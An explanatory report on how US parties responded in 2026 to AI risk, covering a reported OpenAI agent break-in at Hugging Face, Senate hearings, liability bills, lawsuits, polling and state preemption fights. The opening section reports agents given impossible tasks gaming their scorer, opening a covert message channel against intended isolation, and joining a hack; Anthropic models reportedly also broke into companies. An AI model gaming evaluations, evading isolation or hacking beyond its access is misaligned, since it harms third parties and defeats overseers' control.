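METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, investigated with help from Redwood Research. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) puts the number in the tens of thousands. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But some had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and while looking for a way to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another in a system that supplied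 them with software.

Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents worked together on ways to fool the program that scored their work, and about 700 of them eventually joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

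The investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to read more than a thousand very long transcripts with the help of AI agents they called "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR wrote that, apart from the cuts it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The message counts come from a copy of the board, so they are more certain than the account of what the agents under investigation were trying to do.

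The direct damage was modest. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. Politicians were more alarmed by what such agents might break into next.

### From disclosure to investigation

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies' systems. The White House said it was monitoring the situation.

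Two weeks later, figures from both ends of American politics gave the same explanation for that mild response. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, complained of "too cozy a relationship" between AI companies and officials in the White House and the security agencies. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said Trump had done nothing because he believed the companies' billionaire owners were on his side. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*, which carried both interviews, reported that technology companies and their executives had given more than $300 million to support Trump's 2024 campaign and MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave the committee $25 million in 2025.

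The donations are documented, but nobody has shown that they caused the mild response. Trump already opposed most AI regulation because he wanted to stay ahead of China. His administration also did little at first about Anthropic's break-ins, even though he had been in open conflict with the company since February. This suggests that the mild response came more from a general reluctance to regulate than from a favour to one donor.

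On September 10, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, and Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models' risks (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions. He called it "reckless" that the company had not taken stronger action once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue (Solender and Curi, 2026, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*). He also asked, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) describes his letter in detail.

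Conservative and progressive outlets framed the investigation similarly. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* described an "intense bipartisan backlash" against the most advanced models. Common Dreams, a left-wing site that rarely has reason to praise Hawley, ran *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026), with a headline that added that the probe was "only a start". Two articles are a small sample, but conservative and progressive coverage of Gemini and Grok had seldom been this similar.

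The break-in may not have been the only cause of this response. In the seven weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and Hawley's letter, OpenAI and METR published their findings, and on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hawley cited warnings from Anthropic researchers in his letter. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) also tied the burst of cooperation to those warnings, while noting that Congress tends to cooperate after crises. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had written with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to create a federal testing programme, and wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

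Republican leaders resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On 29 September both men met AI executives, who signed voluntary safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

### Where the senators disagreed

Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents the next day. OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's call for new rules as at odds with much of his party. Among Republicans, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards.

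The argument over China only partly followed party lines. Ernst said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that worry and said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly controls its internet, would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

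Gallego's argument is a good reason to doubt that China would tolerate dangerous agents. But it doesn't fully address Ernst's point, because China could control agents at home and still build more powerful ones than America has. Ernst's point doesn't justify doing nothing either, since requiring companies to report break-ins or monitor their tests need not slow them much.

People's views on liability depended more on how they saw companies than on their party. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable when agents hack (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later, Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed making it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out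 AI liability proposal*). Hawley also rejected the companies' request for an antitrust exemption. "They want to write all the regulations," he said, a complaint many left populists would recognise (LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers. Under a negligence rule, the hospital would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. If the law required recklessness, the hospital would have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it.

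Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. That is a much harder standard for victims to meet than the strict liability suggested by his slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. No one at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face, and Ohm pointed out that hacking laws usually require proof that somebody intended the crime.

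Strict liability would give developers a strong reason to prevent damage, and they know far more about their agents than victims do. But it would also make developers pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, which would hurt small companies most. Heavy liability may also make developers less open about failures. METR's investigators wrote that they worried about giving developers a reason not to invite outsiders in after the next incident. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, because companies could no longer choose to stay silent.

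### Regulators from both parties

In October, the Republican-controlled FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, whose *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation began in the summer. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) reported that the demands ran to more than 50 pages each and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and described them as part of a more aggressive posture by the administration. The White House had recently told all AI companies to report incidents immediately, so Trump's position had moved some way since his "hoax" post a month earlier. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children,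 about the safety of its chatbot.

California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had deceived the public about its safety practices and that its conduct was a public nuisance, meaning that it interfered with rights shared by a whole community. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court accepts those figures, they would be better evidence of deception than the break-in, because a company can have an accident without misleading anyone.

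OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's objection has some merit, because Anthropic's models had also broken into other companies' systems. But OpenAI's break-in was the best documented, and the FTC was investigating both companies.

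Bonta wants each of two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted every user OpenAI misled. Bonta is also seeking court orders that would force OpenAI to change its practices, which may matter more than the money.

### What these cases have in common

These cases may have alarmed both parties because each had identifiable victims and a company to blame, and because what the AI produced had no ideological content. The table compares these cases with two failures at Google that mostly angered Republicans, and with Grok's sexualised images.

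| | Victims | Ideological content | Who got the blame | Who objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbots and children** | Named children | None | Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta | Both parties |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | Named girls and women | None | People who posted them, and slow platforms | Both parties |
| **Hugging Face** | A company and its customers | None | OpenAI | Both parties, though Republican leaders resisted new rules |
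| **Gemini's pictures** | No particular person | Race and history | Google | Republicans |
| **Gemma's false accusations** | Two named conservatives | None stated | Google | Republicans |
| **Grok's sexualised images** | Real women and children | None | xAI and Musk | Democrats first, then both parties |

Having a company to blame doesn't explain why some failures alarmed both parties. Republicans blamed Google for Gemini, yet that case stayed partisan, while deepfakes alarmed both parties even though many of the culprits were teenage boys. Identifiable victims explain more, because a grieving parent at a hearing is hard to dismiss. But the Hugging Face attack also alarmed both parties, and its victim was a company that few voters had heard of. Senators were mostly worried about hospitals and banks that no agent had yet attacked.

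In all three bipartisan cases, the AI's output had no ideological content. The same was true of Gemma, the Google model that invented a rape accusation against Blackburn, and a Democrat could have been falsely accused in the same way. But the failure became a story about bias because both publicised victims were conservatives. To alarm both parties, then, a failure must have no obvious connection to one party in either its output or its victims.

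Grok's images met all three conditions, so under this explanation both parties should have objected at once. Instead, most of the early complaints came from Democrats, and the Pentagon went ahead with plans to adopt Grok. The most obvious difference from the Meta case is the owner. Republicans who criticised Musk were taking on a major Trump donor, while Mark Zuckerberg had no comparable standing in the party.

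But Musk's politics only delayed agreement. In January 2026, while the scandal was still in the news, the Senate passed without objection a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make them. Later that month, attorneys general from both parties wrote jointly to xAI. The explanation therefore predicts fairly well whether politicians will agree that something is wrong, but it is a poor guide to how quickly they will speak up and whom they will be willing to punish. Trump's ties to the industry may have had a similar effect after the Hugging Face break-in, when Republican leaders acknowledged risks but resisted binding rules.

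The explanation also leaves out what each party already cares about. A hiring program that rejects qualified Black applicants has identifiable victims, a company to blame and no political opinion in its output. But civil rights has long been a Democratic issue, and the Trump administration removed fairness from its research priorities. Neither party is as closely associated with protecting children or securing computers, so neither makes a political concession by joining the other on those issues.

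Half a dozen cases can support several explanations, especially when the outcomes are already known. Researchers could run a stricter test by describing new AI failures to people who have not heard of them and asking them to rate the victims, the content and the culprit. The researchers would then use those ratings to predict which failures both parties will condemn, and would have to record the predictions before any politician commented.

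## Do voters divide by party over AI risk, and who moves them?

Large majorities in both parties think AI is risky and want the government to keep it under human control. By late 2026, though, Democrats were more alarmed than Republicans, whereas in 2023 Republicans had been more likely to say that the spread of AI worried them.

### How the gap changed sides

Since 2021 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) reported that the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025.

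The parties agreed in June 2025, but their answers were moving in opposite directions, so the agreement may have been temporary. When Pew asked again in June 2026, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, much as before (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). The parties could still have moved apart, since a rise in concern among Democrats can cancel out a fall among Republicans in the national figure.

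Liberals have also overtaken conservatives in concern about a more extreme danger, that AI might cause the end of humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

Other polls from 2026 disagree about how large the party gap is. In YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), majorities of both parties said AI was advancing too quickly, with a gap of only five points. In July, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" after finding almost no difference in how risky each party thought it was. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll from mid-September, found that most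 Democrats and most Republicans cared more about safety than innovation.

A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much wider gap over whether the risks were "very serious". The poll's tables (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) cover 1,401 registered voters. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, then found a wide gap over the speed of AI development (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

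In the table, the gap is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a minus sign means that Republicans were more worried.

| Fieldwork | Pollster and sample | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | Pew | More concerned than excited | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| **9–15 June 2025** | Pew, 5,023 adults | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| **29 May–1 June 2026** | YouGov, 1,604 adult citizens | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | +5 |
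| **Published July 2026** | University of Wisconsin–Madison | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | +1 |
| **15–16 September 2026** | *Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters | Safety is a higher priority than innovation | 80% | 73% | +7 |
| **18–21 September 2026** | YouGov, including 1,401 registered voters | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| **24–28 September 2026** | AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | +22 |

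Only Pew's two rows come from asking the same question of the same kind of sample, so the other rows don't show that the gap jumped from one point in July to 24 in September.

### Why the gap depends on the question

The Wisconsin and YouGov results could both be true of the same voters. The Wisconsin researchers counted everyone who called AI somewhat, mostly or very risky, while YouGov's 24-point gap concerns only people who called the risks "very serious", 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Suppose another 55% of Republicans and 32% of Democrats thought the risks were somewhat serious. Then 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats would think them at least somewhat serious, and the parties would disagree about how serious the danger is rather than whether it exists.

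Wording affects the national figures as well. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In late May, YouGov asked about a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence; 22% of respondents agreed and half disagreed. These answers are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe possible without thinking it certain. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since Politico published its poll in September, after a summer of alarming news.

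The parties differ more when a question involves something one of them already cares about. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and the same was true of protecting workers. But Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on limiting environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

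Concern about China probably explains part of the partisan gap over how fast AI should develop. Politico's respondents mostly accepted that AI might be catastrophic but split over whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind China, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. A Republican may fear AI as much as a Democrat does and still say its pace is about right, because they also think slowing down is dangerous.

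Pew and YouGov also define the parties differently. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. YouGov reports independents separately, and 45% of them called the risks very serious, which is between the two parties' figures. Including leaners usually shrinks the gap between the parties, so this may explain some of the difference between Pew's results and YouGov's.

### Party, job or age?

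Differences between Democrats and Republicans can reflect their education and jobs rather than their politics. A National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper by Nicholas Bloom and Christos Makridis (2026), also called *The Politics of AI*, examined AI use at work with a Gallup panel of workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently. The difference was statistically insignificant among people with the same level of education. After Bloom and Makridis also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI than similar Democrats.

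Differences in education alone can produce such a gap. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of graduates and 15% of non-graduates use AI frequently, whatever their party. If 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are graduates, then 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans will be frequent users.

Fear of losing a job to AI was the exception. Democrats and Republicans did not differ measurably on this through 2025, but by early 2026 they were 4.2 points apart, and differences in education and work did not explain the gap. The gap is small and recent, so it needs confirming with later data, but it fits a broader pattern in which the parties behave alike but increasingly believe different things.

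Age is a less convincing explanation. Young adults favour Democrats, and Gallup (2026) found that the share of people under 30 who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. The AP-NORC poll found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. But in YouGov's poll a few months earlier, adults under 45 were more likely than older adults to expect AI to improve their own lives (45% against 31%) and to think its pace was about right. If young people are not consistently more worried, the age of Democrats' supporters can't explain much of the gap.

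### Trust follows the party in power

The party gap over whom to trust to regulate AI has been wide for longer than the gap over its risks. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, Pew asked 3,605 adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop reported that 54% of Republicans did, compared with 36% of Democrats. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%), while only 33% of Republicans did.

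Respondents were probably judging the government of the day as much as its ability to regulate AI. Overall trust in federal agencies has followed the presidency. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in them rose from 26% in 2024, under Biden, to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. If a Democrat wins the next presidential election, the party gap in trust over AI regulation may well reverse too, even if the regulators and their rules stay the same.

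It is less clear whether trust affects support for rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some AI systems, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. If trust in government drove support for regulation, the change of president should have made Republicans keener on it and Democrats more reluctant.

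The September polls show no sign of that. Democrats still gave safety slightly more priority and were much more likely to think AI was developing too quickly. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI across seven countries. Someone can want strict rules while doubting that the current officials will enforce them, and many Democrats in 2026 seem to hold both views.

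Republicans and Democrats also view AI companies differently. In the Axios Harris poll, which rates the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America each year, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The ratings of Nvidia, Meta and X shifted in the same direction. The newspaper overstated the difference when it wrote that Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. A 12-point gap doesn't show how high either party's rating is, and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

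Anthropic, which the Axios Harris poll included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of only one point and ranked 15th, while OpenAI ranked 68th. That is surprising because the president had called the company "radical left" and "woke" in February. Some respondents may have given their ratings before the attack, but many people had probably never heard of it. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found that 83% of Americans were still unfamiliar with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in October 2026. The dispute went before two federal courts, but it seems to have done little to divide the public over the company.

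Republicans trust AI more than Democrats do, but only a minority of Americans trust it. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2026, down from 31% in 2025, and that Republicans were still the political group most likely to do so. YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal in February 2026, with Republicans more likely to than Democrats.

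### Neither party owns AI

Polls released within five weeks of one another before the midterms ranged from a small Republican lead on AI to a 13-point Democratic lead, which suggests that neither party owned the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported the Republican lead, from a New York Times/Siena poll, on 15 September. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) put Democrats well ahead among registered voters.

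| | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Chose neither party | Democrats' share of those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York Times/Siena, released 15 September** | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| **AP-NORC, 24–28 September** | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |
| **Quinnipiac University, released 29 September** | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| **Navigator Research, 1–5 October** | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |

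Much of the variation between polls comes from how easily respondents could avoid choosing a party. Only 18% avoided choosing in the New York Times/Siena poll. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% said that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, and others gave no preference. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked people to choose between Democrats and "Trump and Republicans", which probably lowered support for Republicans because Trump was unpopular. But Rasmussen Reports, a pollster that conservatives often cite, also found a "significant advantage" for Democrats in its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*.

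The polls also disagree about how AI compares with other issues. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led in the New York Times/Siena poll. In Quinnipiac University's poll, the Democrats' 13-point lead on AI matched their lead on the cost of living and exceeded their leads on the economy and immigration. But the Democrats' hold on the issue is weak because so many voters were unwilling to choose a party. Each party's share was smaller on AI than on any of the other six issues.

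Navigator also found that 44% trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Democrats may have been slightly ahead by October, but neither party had a settled reputation on AI like the one Republicans have traditionally had on crime.

Voters' demand for action is much clearer. In Quinnipiac's poll, 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters thought both Trump's administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). Either party could try to win these voters over. That would be harder for Republicans while their president opposed most regulation, since 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. Democrats had no post-2024 record in office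 on AI to defend, but Rothschild described them as "all over the map" on what to do.

### Did Republicans follow Trump?

Trump's changing remarks in the autumn of 2026 provide a rough test of whether voters follow political leaders on AI risk. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. At a summit with technology executives later that month, he argued that AI companies should "self-regulate", according to Navigator Research. He also signed an order renaming AI "Super Intelligence". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with it, the Washington Examiner reported.

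His tone then softened. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, Bloomberg reported, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

If Republicans take their views on AI from Trump, their worry should have fallen after 14 September and risen somewhat in November. Democrats' worry should have stayed the same or moved the other way. The polls can test only the September change, because all of them finished before November.

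The evidence for a fall comes mainly from the two polls about the pace of AI development. Between late May and late September, the share saying AI was moving too fast fell from 66% to 54% among Republicans and rose from 71% to 76% among Democrats. The gap between the parties grew by 17 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The small rise among Democrats may not be real. About one in twelve Democrats gave YouGov no clear answer, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one. Among Democrats who did answer, roughly 77% told YouGov that AI was moving too fast, almost the same as AP-NORC's 76%. The equivalent figure for Republicans was about 70%, so all the apparent change was among Republicans, as we would expect from a Trump effect.

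But different pollsters conducted the two surveys. YouGov chose its respondents from people who had volunteered for its panel, while NORC recruited its panel by random sampling. Only 1% of YouGov's respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's. It's unlikely that so many people became impatient for faster progress during a summer of warnings and break-ins, so differences between the polls probably produced some of that change. They may have produced some of the Republican change too.

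Navigator Research avoided this problem by repeating its own question. In September, 47% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 48% unfavourably. By 1–5 October, 54% viewed it favourably and 39% unfavourably, a net improvement of 16 points. Among all respondents, the net improvement was 10 points. If Republicans were about two-fifths of the sample, the net improvement among everyone else was about six points. Democrats and independents had no reason to follow Trump, so part of the Republican change probably had another cause, such as early September's frightening news fading.

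Republicans' net view had also been slightly better in December 2025, at plus 17, than it was in October. The October result was a return to normal after a bad month. Trump may have contributed to the recovery, but he didn't make Republicans like AI more than they had before.

*Trump and AI* is the most useful poll for judging Trump's immediate effect, because its interviews took place on the two days after the "hoax" remark. Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation by 73% to 18%. While 77% of them approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% weren't sure. Asked whether Trump himself gave priority to innovation or safety, only 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety, and the rest did not know. Most had therefore missed or misunderstood his position, so they couldn't have been following his cue. The news had had little time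 to spread, however, and the AP-NORC interviews began eight days later.

Voters as a whole hadn't turned against regulation either. In a Rasmussen Reports poll that ended on 20 September, 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, compared with 61% in March, a difference within the margin of error. Support could still have fallen among Republicans if a rise among Democrats offset it.

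Many other things happened in those weeks. Anthropic researchers had warned in early September that AI might kill everyone, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley had just opened his investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The summit followed on 29 September, and throughout this period midterm candidates of both parties were arguing about data centers.

Most of these events should have worried both parties, so they don't easily explain why only Republicans became less likely to say that AI was moving too fast. Amodei's call might explain it. In May, saying that AI was advancing too quickly mostly expressed unease, but by late September it could sound like support for slowing American companies while China carried on. Republicans who worried about China may therefore have changed their answer without changing their view of the danger or hearing anything from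 Trump.

Republicans also heard conflicting messages, with Hawley and Steve Bannon calling for tougher action while Trump dismissed the threat. Musk, the technology executive whom Republicans like best, has warned about AI for years while building it. Navigator Research put his net favourability among Republicans at plus 31 points and Mark Zuckerberg's at minus 12. OpenAI's Sam Altman was unknown to 65% of Americans. If technology executives can sway Republican voters at all, Musk is by far the best placed to do it.

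The polls make a modest Trump effect plausible but don't establish one. A better test would have the same pollster ask the same question before and after the remark. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the "before" data, with answers by party to the same core questions in February and March and again in June and July. Another round would show whether Republicans' answers had changed since the summer, though it still couldn't separate the effect of Trump's remark from that of other events that autumn.

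### Evidence from experiments

An experiment can measure the effect of a politician's name by attaching it to a statement for a random half of respondents. YouGov did something close to this in late May, when it polled people on statements about AI without revealing who had made them. 83% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean, and people who disliked the pope agreed about as often as people who liked him. YouGov suggests that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That is reasonable, but without a second group who saw his name, we can't tell how many people it would have put off.

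A full version of this experiment with Trump's name would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point effect among them. Most of the polls above interviewed a few hundred.

In an experiment in December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

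People's choices depended most on whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation. They chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. Whether government or companies were in charge and whether the rules were national or international each had only about a quarter as much effect. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

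People on the left and right did not differ in which proposals they preferred, and ideology did not predict support for regulation in general. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. These results are good evidence that disagreement about AI does not automatically follow from ideology. If Americans are dividing by party, the cause is more likely to be something about American politics than conservatism itself.

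The result is weaker evidence about Americans in particular, because the comparison of left and right combined all seven countries and Americans were about a seventh of the sample. If the American left and right had differed by 14 points and people elsewhere not at all, the combined difference would have been about two points, which the researchers could easily have missed. Left and right are also not the same as Democrat and Republican, and the experiment took place nine months before Trump's "hoax" remark.

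In an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024), cited by Bullock and colleagues, framing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology. Research on cues would instead suggest that the least informed people are the easiest to sway. People may need some knowledge to find a frame about jobs convincing, whereas they can follow a party leader's cue out of loyalty alone.

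Neither experiment tested the effect of a party leader's words or of news about a particular AI failure, so they can't show whether Trump's remark, the Hugging Face break-in or any of the earlier scandals changed voters' minds.

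## How has party politics shaped AI legislation?

Members of Congress are more divided by party over AI than their voters are, though they began by cooperating. In 2024 House leaders set up a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which published a 253-page report with 85 recommendations at the end of the year. In a June 2026 article by NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said all 24 members had co-sponsored the ideas. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of the bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt".

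### Where members of Congress stand

Anusha Mathur, who wrote the NOTUS article, used public statements and bills to label 256 members of Congress, a little under half of the total, as "critical", "positive" or "mixed" on AI. Mathur usually labelled members critical if they had sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws, and positive if they had called for deregulation to help AI grow. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels in response.

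Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

Mathur called the method "inherently subjective". The first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but their offices objected, and the resulting changes lowered the critical share of the 134 Democrats surveyed by about nine points. Only one Republican office asked for a change, saying its boss was very positive, not mixed. The Democrats may have been correcting a crude label, or they may have wanted to avoid looking hostile to a rich industry.

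The labels also combine attitudes toward AI's danger with attitudes toward regulation. A Republican who fears AI but distrusts federal agencies could easily be labeled positive. The survey is therefore good evidence that the parties in Congress disagree about regulation, but weaker evidence that they disagree about the danger.

Republicans mostly gave economic and strategic reasons. Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government is involved, the better, and Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue". None of the Republicans Mathur quoted mentioned biased chatbots.

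Some alliances cross party lines. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% federal stake in major AI companies, and Trump said within days that he would discuss public stakes with them, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* described Tea Party veterans protesting against data centers, and progressives planning to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

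### The fight over state laws

Whether to preempt state AI rules divided Republicans more than any other AI question. In 2025 House Republicans proposed to block most state and local AI rules for ten years, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from Trump's budget bill. The senators were less united than that vote suggests. By then so many people had condemned the ban that, as Mathur wrote, Republican senators seemed to have almost no choice but to vote for removal.

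Within months the White House and its allies tried again to block state AI laws. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans "openly split". Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate" AI. Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defence bill but left it out. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called preemption "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

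Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025 that created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations, forces companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, or makes models "alter their truthful outputs". The order exempts child-safety laws. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that many legal experts expect the order to be challenged in court, because only Congress can preempt state law. It adds that the order may discourage states from passing new laws whatever the courts decide.

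In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, which the order could not do. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, Biometric Update reported. Under the proposal, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and could still decide where companies build data centers and how they use AI themselves.

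### "Truthful outputs" and Colorado

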